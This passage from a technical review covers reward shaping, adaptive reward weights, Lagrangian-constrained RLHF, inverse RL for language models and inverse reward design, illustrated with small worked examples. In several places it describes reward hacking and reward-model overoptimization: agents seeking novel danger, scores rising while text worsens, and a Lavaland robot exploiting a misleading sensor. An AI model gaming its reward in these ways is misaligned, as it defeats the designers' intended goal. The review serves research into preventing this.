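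Discounting can also make the shaping term penalize progress. With gamma at 0.9, a move from a state with potential 10 to one with potential 11 earns 0.9 × 11 - 10 = -0.1. Müller and Kudenko show that any potential that varies continuously gives some wrong signals like this when the change is small. They instead used potentials that grow exponentially, so each step of progress is large relative to the potential already reached.

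They also tried adding a constant to the potential at every non-terminal state. This preserves the optimal policy but shifts the reward for every step that doesn't end the episode. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, each step gives a reward of −1. Only two of the shifts they tried, 0 and +1 per step, produced policies that reliably solved the task. The +1 shift, which cancels the −1 reward, gave the best results. On a pole-balancing task, where each step gives a reward of +1, the agent's performance was close to zero with every positive shift.

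The constant can't apply to terminal states, because their potentials must stay at zero. A large shift therefore also creates a large one-off reward or penalty for ending the episode. In a version of the grid where each step gave a reward of −1, some runs got stuck heading for a state where an earlier episode had run out of time.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve a poor potential as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is possible without changing the optimal policies, provided the potentials carry a time index:

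F = gamma × Φ_(t+1)(s') - Φ_t(s)

When the agent arrives at s' at time t + 1, the shaping term adds the potential of s' at that time. When the agent leaves, the term must subtract the same number, even if the designer has since revised the potential. If the potential at B falls from 0.5 to 0.2 while the agent is there, the term still subtracts 0.5 when it leaves. Subtracting the new value would let the agent keep part of the bonus on each visit. With potentials indexed by time in this way, the sum cancels as before and leaves minus the starting potential.

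A potential that changes over time must meet the same conditions as a fixed one, including the one on terminal states. Bahrpeyma cautions that the source of the changes also matters. If the potential follows a timetable, the designer can treat time as part of the state, and the theorem applies. If it depends on the learner's own estimates or stored experience, those would also have to be part of the state. The theorem would then apply to this much larger combined system, which wouldn't guarantee that the best policy for the original task is unchanged.

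### The attempt to use arbitrary advice

People often find it easier to say which actions are good than to assign a potential to every state. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such advice into a changing potential. Their method learns a second value function, Φ(s, a), which treats the advice as a cost. Once it has settled, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = -advice(s, a) + gamma × Φ(s', a')

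where a' is the next action. Rearranging gives gamma × Φ(s', a') - Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a), so the shaping term pays out exactly the advice. It also appeared to inherit the guarantee, as it was a difference of potentials.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the flaw in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. This potential depends on the action as well as the state, so the term left after cancellation, -Φ(s, a), differs between actions and can change which one looks best. The agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before choosing. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that adding back the initial potential was enough, so starting it at zero would make the correction unnecessary. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this holds only for the agent's first step, after which the correction has to use the current potential.

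The loop example shows this failure. If the advice is 0.5 for each move from A to B, the method eventually adds 0.5 to the reward for each of those moves, and the agent goes back to looping for a return of 2.63.

Behboudian and colleagues tested the original method on a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the best route, even when they increased random exploration, but it did with the correction. With good advice, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Good advice pushes Φ further below zero as training goes on, so the correction subtracts more from the recommended actions than the earlier shaping rewards had added.

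Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), doesn't change the reward. The agent learns its estimates from the task reward and learns the advice separately. When it picks an action, it adds the advice to its estimate with a weight that starts at 1 and falls to 0 over training. On the four-square grid, PIES found the best route despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice. Good advice also sped up learning on a larger grid and a pole-balancing task. But Behboudian and colleagues tuned how fast the weight fell, using 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice on the four-square grid. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't make that choice in advance.

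### Terms that depend on the action

The bonus of 0.2 in the loop example changes how much the agent gains by heading for the goal, but heading for the goal is still the best choice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADOPS, a method that allows such changes. It accepts any bonus and corrects it only where it would change which actions are best.

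ADOPS estimates future task reward and future bonuses separately. If an action looks worse than the current policy on task reward, the method lowers the action's bonus just enough that it also looks worse in total. Otherwise, the method raises the bonus where necessary so that the action looks at least as good in total.

In the loop with the harmful bonus of 0.5, an agent whose current policy is to head for the goal gets a return of 1 from B. If it first goes back to A and then heads for the goal, it gets 0.9 × 1.40 = 1.26, of which only 0.81 is task reward. ADOPS therefore subtracts slightly more than 0.26 from the reward for moving from B to A, which brings the return from going back to just under 1. With a bonus of 0.2, the return from going back is already 0.99, so ADOPS changes nothing.

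The proof assumes that the training algorithm won't settle on a policy if changing one action in one state would give a policy that does better under any mixture of the two policies. Forbes and colleagues consider this reasonable for any competent algorithm, but the 1999 theorem requires no such assumption. The correction also relies on value estimates that may be wrong, especially early in training.

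They tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. An uncorrected bonus can lead agents to seek out danger because it is novel, a habit researchers have nicknamed "dancing with skulls".

Earlier methods for keeping such bonuses from changing the best policy did badly in this game. One let the agent keep its exploration bonuses until the last step of the episode and then subtracted them all. Because of discounting, the subtraction has to grow with the delay. With gamma at 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode would become a penalty of about 23,000 at the end. Agents trained this way never scored. Another method, PIES, did well at first, but its scores dropped as the bonus faded out and never recovered.

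All versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the uncorrected bonus. The best version, which introduced the correction gradually, did so by a statistically significant margin over 20 runs (p = 0.038). This is encouraging evidence that an agent can keep useful bonuses throughout training, although it comes from a single game.

### What deep reinforcement learning adds

The 1999 and 2012 proofs compare the exact solutions of two decision problems. Deep reinforcement learning approximates those solutions with neural networks, and some of its standard techniques can prevent the cancellation or make learning unstable.

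One example is replay buffers, which many algorithms use to store past transitions and train on them repeatedly, so that they learn more from each attempt. If the potential has changed since a transition took place, the stored shaping reward is out of date. Suppose the potential at B was 0.5 and is now 0.8, and the software updates only the part of each stored reward for arriving at a state. Moving from A to B now adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, but leaving B still subtracts only 0.5. Looping forever is then worth about 1.42 and going to the goal only 1.17, so the best policy is again to loop forever.

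The software can avoid this by storing both potentials with each transition. The potentials then cancel along the path the agent originally took, but a training batch mixes rewards from many versions of the potential, so the network's target keeps changing. Recomputing both potentials with the current potential function gives a valid fixed-potential problem, but the problem changes slightly after each update. Bahrpeyma suggests freezing the potential for a stretch of training and emptying the buffer when it changes, which discards data. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options.

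In 2026, Müller and Kudenko used a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, to update potentials during training. They cited the 2012 theorem as their guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Bahrpeyma couldn't tell from the published description how the method recomputes stored rewards, and so couldn't confirm the guarantee.

An agent can use its own estimate of a state's value as the potential, which takes no extra work and improves with training. But the estimate then affects the rewards that train it, so an error can feed back into later estimates. Researchers have analysed this feedback for tables of values, but those results don't carry over to neural networks that learn from stored data. A network also won't necessarily output zero at a terminal state, so the software has to set the potential to zero there.

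Reward normalisation, which rescales rewards during training to keep them a manageable size, can also change the best policy. Dividing every reward by the same positive number is harmless. But if the divisor is 1 when the agent arrives at B and 2 when it leaves, the agent gains 0.45 and loses only 0.225 after discounting. Normalisation that also subtracts an average shifts every reward by a constant, which Müller and Kudenko warn can change the best policy in tasks that end. In the loop example, adding 0.2 to the reward for every step makes looping worth 2 and going to the goal worth only 1.28.

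## How are the weights on fixed reward components changed during training?

Potential-based shaping is safe because it changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount. Changing a weight doesn't work that way. In the three-route example, raising w from 0.50 to 0.58 helps Fast a lot, Middle a little and Slow not at all:

| Route | Reward at w = 0.50 | Reward at w = 0.58 | Change |
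|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6.00 | 6.64 | +0.64 |
| Middle | 6.50 | 6.58 | +0.08 |
| Slow | 6.00 | 5.52 | -0.48 |

The best route switches from Middle to Fast. This may be what the developer wants, but no theorem guarantees that changing w preserves the original best route, so the outcome depends on the rule used to change w. Researchers have tried rules based on the task reward, a target, or the learner's gradients.

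### Tuning a weight to raise the task reward

Hu and colleagues train a policy on r + z × f, where r is the task reward, f is the guidance and z is the weight on the guidance. They tune z by bi-level optimisation, in which the inner problem is to find the best policy for a given z and the outer problem is to find the z whose policy earns the most task reward.

Solving the inner problem completely for each z would take a full training run every time, so Hu and colleagues alternate small steps. Write J_r and J_f for the policy's expected returns in task reward and in guidance, and θ for its parameters. With a single weight, one version of their method comes down to two updates:

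θ' = θ + α × [∇J_r(θ) + z × ∇J_f(θ)]

z' = z + β × α × ∇J_r(θ') · ∇J_f(θ)

Here α and β are step sizes, and ∇ marks a gradient. The dot product in the second line is positive when following the guidance also raises the task return. The weight therefore grows when the guidance helps and shrinks when it harms, and it can fall below zero, which turns a bonus into a penalty.

An earlier example added a bonus of 1 for Slow, which taught the robot the wrong route. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per route, exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, and at first takes each route a third of the time. The dot product is then about -0.019, so z falls. Once z is below 0.5, Middle has the highest shaped reward again. But if the robot already takes Slow 98% of the time, the dot product is only about -0.00014, over 100 times smaller, so the method corrects bad guidance best while the policy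 is still trying alternatives.

Hu and colleagues let a neural network choose a different weight, z, for each state and action. In their pole-balancing task, they reversed the bonus so that it penalised pushes in the right direction. An agent that used the reversed bonus without weighting it performed badly throughout. Two versions of the weighted method learned negative weights and kept the pole up for about 180 of 200 steps, roughly as long as an agent trained without the bonus in the same setting.

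The agent learned faster still with a single weight for all states, whether the bonus was good or reversed. The single weight did worse when the researchers reversed the bonus only for a pole leaning left. Weights that vary by state seem worth the slower learning only when the bonus is better in some states than in others.

The outer problem can also lack a clear answer. At z = 0.5, Slow and Middle tie at 6.5 on the shaped reward, but their task returns are 6 and 6.5, so the task return of the best policy could be either number. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rules this out by requiring that the inner problem have only one best policy or that all its best policies have the same task return.

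*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses Bayesian optimisation to search for the outer weights for language models without a gradient. The weights apply to scores for individual tokens, including estimates of how much each token contributed to the reward for the whole response. The method trains with one set of weights and uses the results to choose the next.

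### Raising a weight while a target is missed

Hu and colleagues' method needs a task reward that everyone agrees on. A developer who cares about two reward components may not have one, but may still be able to set a target for one of the components. For example, the developer may want the delivery robot to be as fast as possible, provided that its average safety is at least 5.

The standard tool for this is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ that rises while the policy misses the target and falls while the policy exceeds it. The robot trains on speed + λ × safety, and after each round the developer's software sets

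λ ← λ + η × (5 - average safety)

with a floor at zero. Suppose η is 0.1, λ starts at 0.7, and the robot always takes the best route for the current λ. Fast scores 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 11.4 against 11.2 for Middle, so the robot takes Fast. Its safety of 2 misses the target by 3, and λ rises to 1.0. Now Middle wins, with a safety of 6, and λ drops by 0.1 a round until it is back at 0.7 and the robot returns to Fast.

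Over each cycle of four rounds, the robot averages 7.75 for speed and exactly 5 for safety. This is the best average that meets the target, and no single route achieves it. However, if training ends on the wrong round, the developer gets a robot that always takes Fast.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's comparisons of responses. They collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a reward model on one set and a cost model on the other. Both models stay fixed while the policy trains on helpfulness - λ × cost. The multiplier follows

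ln λ ← ln λ + α × λ × (average cost - limit)

The logarithm keeps λ positive. With λ at 1 and α at 0.01, λ rises by about 2% when the average cost is 2 above the limit and falls by about 2% when it is 2 below.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the paper's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labellers. The multiplier can't explain the whole drop, because each round also added new human judgements and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A better test is the paper's comparison of the multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, a baseline it confusingly calls "reward shaping". With GPT-4 as the judge, very high and very low weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the changing multiplier.

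Dai and colleagues wanted every response in Safe RLHF to be harmless, but they limited the average cost instead because the stricter condition was too hard to train on. A model can therefore meet the limit and still produce harmful responses. For example, nine responses with a cost of -1 and one with a cost of +5 average -0.4, which meets a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) instead counts a response as safe only if its own cost is zero or less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and adds one.

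*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) used multipliers to stop a component from rising too far. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and beyond a certain score, called the proxy point, higher scores go with worse text. The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one component for overlap with a human's reply and another for matching that reply's intent. The policy's main objective was to stay close to the original model, and the multipliers pushed each component towards its proxy point. In the best version, a multiplier could be between -1 and 1, so a component that overshot its proxy point could get a negative weight.

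This version beat fixed weights chosen after the same number of preliminary runs, and its results held up better when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. Finding the proxy points requires a trusted measure of quality, though. Moskovitz and colleagues used an average of other automatic text metrics instead of human ratings.

They also acknowledge the cycling problem, since the theory guarantees convergence only for the averages over training, not for the final policy. Practical fixes cause other problems. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that the smooth function Moskovitz and colleagues used to bound the multipliers kept them high for too long after the policy had met its targets, and replaces it with a simple cut-off. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy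 Optimization* (2024) describes Safe RLHF as more complex and unstable than ordinary RLHF.

More recent methods either correct problems with the changing multiplier or avoid using one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates so that the final policy converges. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the trade-off while the model writes its response, without changing the model's parameters.

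### A bonus for new trade-offs

Lu and colleagues wanted weights that adapt without a target for each component. Their main experiments trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on Math500, a set of mathematics problems. The reward had three components, each either 0 or 1. Accuracy depends on whether the final answer is correct, conciseness on how the response's length compares with the average length of earlier responses, and clarity on whether the response contains explicit reasoning steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second".

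Their simpler algorithm starts from weights that a person has chosen. It keeps a record of the best trade-offs so far, meaning the saved versions of the model (checkpoints) that no other checkpoint beats on one component without losing on another. Together these form the Pareto front. The hypervolume is the size of the region of scores that the front covers, and a new checkpoint's contribution, ΔHV, is how much it adds to that region. The algorithm then multiplies every reward in the next training step by

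0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(ΔHV)

With the route scores divided by ten, Middle is at (0.7, 0.6) and covers an area of 0.42. A checkpoint that takes Fast, at (1.0, 0.2), adds a strip with an area of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so its multiplier is 0.59. A checkpoint that adds no area has a multiplier of 0.5.

The multiplier makes the policy learn more from a step that follows a discovery, but it is the same for all three components, so their relative weights never change.

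The bonus may have no effect under GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Lu and colleagues used in several of their experiments. In its usual form, GRPO compares each response's reward with the rewards for other responses to the same prompt, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards. A multiplier shared by all the rewards, such as this bonus, cancels out. If Lu and colleagues used this form, any gains seen with the bonus under GRPO must come from something else, such as random variation between runs.

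The bonus had mixed results. With weights that favoured accuracy, it raised GRPO's accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850 and shortened responses from 701 tokens to 619. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.825. Under REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm in which the multiplier doesn't cancel as it does in GRPO, the bonus improved all three components for two of the three sets of weights.

### Following the gradients

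The second algorithm does change the relative weights, and it doesn't need a person to set preferences. At each step it computes a separate gradient for each component and updates the weights by

I_i = ∇J_i · (∇J_1 + ∇J_2 + ∇J_3)

w_i ← w_i × exp(η × I_i / μ)

and then divides the weights by their total so that they add up to 1. J_i is the expected return from component i, η is the learning rate, and μ controls how cautiously the weights move. The influence I_i is large when component i has a long gradient, which suggests that it still has a lot to learn, and when its gradient points the same way as the others.

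Suppose the policy has two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 0) for accuracy, (1, 0) for clarity and (0, 1) for conciseness. The gradients add up to (3, 1), so the influences are 6, 3 and 1. With η/μ at 0.1 and equal starting weights, the new weights are 0.426 for accuracy, 0.316 for clarity and 0.258 for conciseness.

Lu and colleagues derive the rule by asking which weights would most increase the unweighted sum of the three returns after one policy update. The rule therefore still reflects a preference, because the sum counts one point of accuracy the same as one point of clarity. Its structure resembles that of the bi-level method, with this sum in place of the task reward.

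Equal weights already follow the gradient of the plain sum, which is by definition the direction that raises the sum fastest. In the example, the new weights raise the sum by 3.76 per unit of learning rate, compared with 3.33 for equal weights, but only because they produce a longer step. Per unit of distance moved, they raise it slightly less, by 3.15 compared with 3.16. A larger learning rate with equal weights might bring a similar benefit.

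The table gives the results under GRPO, with weights in the order accuracy, conciseness, clarity. Each figure is an average over all the checkpoints on a run's Pareto front, so it doesn't describe a single finished model.

| Training run | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed weights 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
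| Gradient rule | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| Fixed weights 0.25, 0.375, 0.375, normal clipping | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |

Compared with equal fixed weights, the gradient rule shortened responses by about a quarter while accuracy and clarity rose slightly. But the training set-up was unusual. Lu and colleagues set the clipping limits, which restrict how far a single update can change the policy, so high that they had practically no effect. They also left the KL penalty, which discourages drift from a reference model, out of the reward, although their settings still list a small KL coefficient of 0.001. Both safeguards are standard, but they break the assumption in the rule's derivation that the overall gradient is a weighted sum of the separate gradients.

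The last row of the table comes from the experiment with the hypervolume bonus, where the fixed-weight runs used normal clipping and a constant learning rate. One of those runs nearly matches the gradient rule on all three components, so much of the rule's advantage may come from how badly the fixed-weight runs did in the modified set-up.

The way the weights changed also makes it hard to attribute the shorter responses to them. The gradient rule cut the weight on conciseness from a third to about 0.2, yet it produced the shortest responses in the modified set-up. In the fixed-weight runs with that set-up, raising the conciseness weight from 0.25 to 0.375 barely changed response length.

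The advantage was less uniform with other training algorithms. Under REINFORCE, the gradient rule beat all three fixed settings on every component, with an accuracy of 0.802 against 0.764 for the best of them. Under RLOO, it gave shorter and clearer responses but was less accurate than one of the fixed settings (0.820 against 0.830). The rule reached its Pareto fronts in about six fewer steps on average, out of roughly 70. However, computing separate gradients takes time, and a typical run took 24 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 14 for the hypervolume method.

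Lu and colleagues also found better trade-offs on other mathematics problems, on a database-coding task and with three other models. With Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, shorter responses were consistently less accurate, and both algorithms brought only limited gains. Qwen3-8B could give shorter responses without losing accuracy. The evidence for dynamic weights is therefore strongest where the reward components conflict least, which is where the choice of weights matters least.

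### Do fixed weights miss some trade-offs?

Lu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for changing the weights during training. They argue that a fixed weighted sum provably can't reach the non-convex regions of a Pareto front, where the front curves inwards.

Suppose Middle instead scored 6 for speed and 5 for safety. Fast, at (10, 2), and Slow, at (3, 9), would each beat it on only one measure. Yet no value of w would make Middle the best route. The better of Fast and Slow scores at least 6 at every w, while Middle reaches 6 only when all the weight is on speed, where Fast scores 10.

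But a robot that flips a coin between Fast and Slow averages 6.5 for speed and 5.5 for safety, which beats Middle on both. Once the robot can choose at random, Middle is no longer on the Pareto front. Choosing at random between any two policies at the start of each episode gives average returns on the straight line between theirs, so the set of achievable averages is convex.

According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), one of the two surveys that Lu and colleagues cite for their claim, developers need the full Pareto front only when policies must be deterministic. If policies can be random, it is enough to have the policies that are best under some fixed weights, and mixtures of them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*. Language models normally pick each token at random, so they belong to the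 second case, where the Pareto front has no dents.

Lu and colleagues attribute the non-convexity to the complicated relationship between a network's parameters and its returns. This relationship can indeed cause training to get stuck or prevent a particular network from representing some mixtures, but these problems make good policies hard to find whether the weights move or stay fixed. Non-convexity can also appear if the model always picks its most likely token, or if people care about something other than average returns. For example, a customer may prefer a moderately safe trip every time to a coin flip between a reckless trip and a slow one.

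Even if there is a real dent, changing the weights would only partly solve the problem. If the weights settle, the rest of training effectively uses fixed weights and has the same blind spots. The policy could pass through a dented region before then, and a developer who saves checkpoints could keep one from there, but the update rule is not designed to reach that region.

Qiu and colleagues identify a better-founded weakness of fixed weights: they give developers poor control. In the original three-route example, Middle, Fast and all mixtures of the two tie at w = 4/7, but Middle alone scores best just below that value and Fast alone just above it. A developer who wants Fast on 30% of trips therefore can't specify that mixture by choosing w.

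Their preferred alternative, Tchebycheff scalarization, weights each component's shortfall from its best achievable score and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. The best scores here are 10 for speed and 9 for safety. If the two shortfalls count equally, the best policy is always to take Middle, which falls short by 3 on each. If the speed shortfall counts double, the best policy takes Fast on 30% of trips and Middle on the rest. The preference weights can stay fixed throughout, so better control doesn't require a rule that adjusts them in response to training.

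### What the bound on the weights proves

Lu and colleagues prove a theorem about their gradient rule, which says that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded:

w_i / w_j ≤ (starting ratio) × exp(2 × K × C² × ℓ)

K is the number of components, C is the maximum length of a component's gradient, and ℓ is the sum of the step sizes η/μ. This sum must be finite. The theorem rules out a weight of exactly zero.

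The bound can be very loose. With three components and C = ℓ = 1, it allows one weight to be e⁶, or about 403, times another. The weights on two of the three components could drop from a third to about 0.0025 each, and those components would then have almost no effect on the policy. If C were 2, the bound would allow a ratio of about 26 billion.

The proof doesn't depend on the direction in which the weights move. It requires only that each influence has a maximum size and that the steps add up to a finite total. The theorem would hold with the same bound even if I_i had a minus sign in front of it, so that the rule took weight away from the components with the most to contribute.

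## What does each approach assume about the supervision available?

Suppose people living along the Middle route start complaining about noise, so the delivery robot should take Middle by day and Slow at night. Its reward still covers only speed and safety. The supervision available determines whether the developer can fix this with IRL, reweighting or additive shaping.

With IRL, the developer first needs recordings of a human driving at night, because daytime trips don't show what the driver does after dark. The reward must also be able to express why the driver's choice changes. No single value of w fits a driver who takes Middle by day and Slow by night, except 3/7, where the routes tie and the robot has no reason to prefer either one at any time. The developer therefore has to add noise, or at least the time of day, to the feature map, the list of measured properties that the reward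 may depend on.

IRL also needs a model of how the driver's choices relate to their goals. Ng and Russell assumed that the expert always acts optimally, and Ziebart and colleagues assumed that experts are more likely to choose better paths. If the driver avoids Middle at night only because of roadworks, IRL with either model can wrongly infer a preference for quiet. Finally, most IRL methods need to run the policy while they learn the reward.

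Reweighting needs no driver, but it needs a way to measure noise. Without one, the developer can lower w below 3/7, but the robot will then take Slow all day as well. Together, the components also have to cover everything that matters, since no choice of weights can make up for a missing one.

The developer then needs a standard for deciding whether a change in the weights is an improvement. For a Lagrange multiplier, the standard is a target. Of the two algorithms from Lu and colleagues, the hypervolume method needs weights that a person has chosen, and a separate validation set on which the software tests the model after every training step. The gradient rule needs neither, but it treats any rise in the plain sum of the components as an improvement, which makes sense only if the components are on comparable scales. If noise ran from 0 to 100 and speed from 0 to 10, noise would dominate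 the sum.

Additive shaping assumes that the task reward is already right. A potential-based term would preserve the robot's preference for Middle at night, because the theorem guarantees that such terms leave the optimal policy unchanged, even when the task reward is wrong. A night-time bonus of more than 0.5 for Slow would change the route, but the bonus would then be part of the objective, and the developer would have to get its size right.

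### What recent language-model methods need

PARED, a recent IRL method for language models from Wiliński and colleagues, needs expert responses and a feature map. A separate language model scores helpfulness and harmlessness, two of the eight features in their map, so the developer also has to trust that model's scores. If the experts are witty, the reward can capture this only as far as wit affects the eight features.

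R-AIRL needs the expert's written reasoning as well as the final answer. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume this reasoning is close to optimal under some hidden reward. They worried that a discriminator trained to separate expert text from model text would mostly learn to recognise the expert's style. They therefore count the model's own attempts as good examples if the final answer matches the expert's, and as bad examples otherwise. They also add corrupted copies of the expert's reasoning to the bad examples.

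The method compares a final answer with a known one, as a simple mathematics verifier does, although Fanconi and colleagues describe it as working without an external verifier. The method therefore suits tasks with short answers that a program can match, and would be hard to apply to essays.

Two other methods need only questions and good answers. In RARO, from *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), a critic compares an expert's answer with the model's and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model writes the answers and acts as the critic. RAL, from *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026), uses a separate judge that sees one answer at a time and estimates the probability that it came from the reference set. That probability is the reward, except that badly formatted answers get zero.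 Because the judge must infer what makes an answer good, RAL also needs a capable enough judge.

Cai and colleagues argue that expert answers are plentiful in many fields where verifiers are scarce, and give highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange as an example. These answers are easy to collect, but a developer who uses them has to assume that upvotes reflect quality.

VARL needs both demonstrations and a verifier. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the two by multiplication:

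reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × D(features of the response)

D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the response. (In the earlier description of GAIL, D was the probability that the policy produced it.) A correct bug fix with a D of 0.7 gets a reward of 0.7, and an incorrect one gets zero whatever its D.

Multiplying the two signals avoids having to choose a weight between them, but it still implies a trade-off. A model that is correct 60% of the time with an average D of 0.5 on its correct answers earns 0.30, the same as one that is correct 50% of the time with an average of 0.6.

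VARL also uses a feature map, because a discriminator given raw text can rely on irrelevant differences such as wordiness or formatting. For bug fixing, the map only removes the model's reasoning and keeps the code. For stories, a language model writes a compressed description. Stories have no verifier in the usual sense, so Damani and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each story was better than a human one.

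The table lists what the developer has to supply. All of the methods also need prompts and a model to train.

| Method | Expert examples | Check or score for outputs | Other inputs and choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARED (Wiliński and colleagues) | Responses | Language-model scores for two features | Feature map |
| R-AIRL (Fanconi and colleagues) | Reasoning and final answers | Match with the expert's final answer | Ways to corrupt the reasoning |
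| RARO (Cai and colleagues) | Answers | None | Rewards for ties |
| RAL (Bou and colleagues) | Answers | Format check | A capable judge model |
| VARL (Damani and colleagues) | Responses | Verifier | Feature map |
| Hypervolume method (Lu and colleagues) | None | A scorer for each component | Human-chosen weights, validation set |
| Gradient rule (Lu and colleagues) | None | A scorer for each component | Comparable scales |

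The amount of data varies too. Wiliński and colleagues used 4,000 demonstrations in one setting and 500 in another, all written by a stronger language model. Damani and colleagues used 22,000 human bug fixes and 25,000 human stories.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

People usually write a reward with particular situations in mind, and it may be wrong in others. To address this problem, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed an approach between IRL and shaping in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The designer still writes a reward by hand, but the robot uses it as evidence about what the designer wanted, much as IRL uses a demonstration.

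Their method assumes that the designer had a known training environment in mind and tended to choose a reward that works well there:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return)

The "true return" is what the robot would earn on average under the true reward if it followed the written one in the training environment. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. At β = 0, the designer picks the written reward at random, so it carries no information about the true one.

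The robot then uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the written reward to the true one:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β × true return) / Z

P(true reward) is the probability the robot assigns to a candidate true reward before it sees the written reward. Z is the sum of exp(β × true return) over every reward the designer could have written, and the robot has to recalculate it for each candidate true reward.

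Suppose the training map has two equally long paths to the target, one entirely on dirt and one that crosses a single patch of grass. The designer can write a reward that favours dirt or one that favours grass, and chooses the first. The table shows how likely that choice is under three candidate true rewards when β is 2.

| Candidate true reward | True return on the dirt path | True return on the grass path | Probability of writing "favour dirt" |
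|---|---|---|---|
| Grass -1, lava 0 | 0 | -1 | 0.88 |
| Grass -1, lava -10 | 0 | -1 | 0.88 |
| Grass +1, lava 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.12 |

If the robot started out considering all three equally likely, it now considers each of the first two about seven times as likely as the third. It has learned that the designer dislikes grass, but it has learned nothing about lava. The training map had no lava, so a reward that ignores lava would have worked equally well there whatever the designer thought of lava.

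In larger problems, Z takes a lot of computation because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of possible written rewards. The other turns the problem into IRL. The robot computes how it would behave under the written reward in the training environment, treats this as β expert demonstrations, and runs maximum entropy IRL on them.

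The robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. If it maximised its average reward over the candidate reward functions, it would behave as though the average were certain to be right. The researchers instead sampled a set of candidates and had the robot choose the path with the highest worst-case reward. This worked better when the robot used the worst candidate for each step rather than a single worst candidate for the whole path. They suggest this is because a single candidate may not assign low reward to every type of terrain.

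"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland and measured how often the robot's path touched lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. A robot that took the written reward literally would drive straight through lava if that was the shortest way. The robot that used inverse reward design went around lava because it treated the designer's view of lava as unknown, since the training maps had none.

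A second version tested reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that followed the written reward literally could head for the lava if that reward relied on the first sensor. The robot using inverse reward design treated both sensors as equally plausible guides, so it went to the real target, where they agreed.

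The harder versions had no lava feature, and the robot saw 50 numbers for each square instead. When the designer's reward was a linear function of those numbers, the method avoided lava about as well as before. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labelled it a target, and the robot had only these labels to infer from.

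Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unexpected things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. The inference requires repeated planning, which is slow in complex environments. The method also assumes that a linear reward over the given features is close to the true one. This assumption would probably fail if, for example, the features were just the red, green and blue values of each square. The formula treats the designer's errors as random, although real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. The researchers, rather than outside designers, supplied the written rewards, and in the two simplest versions they picked them at random.

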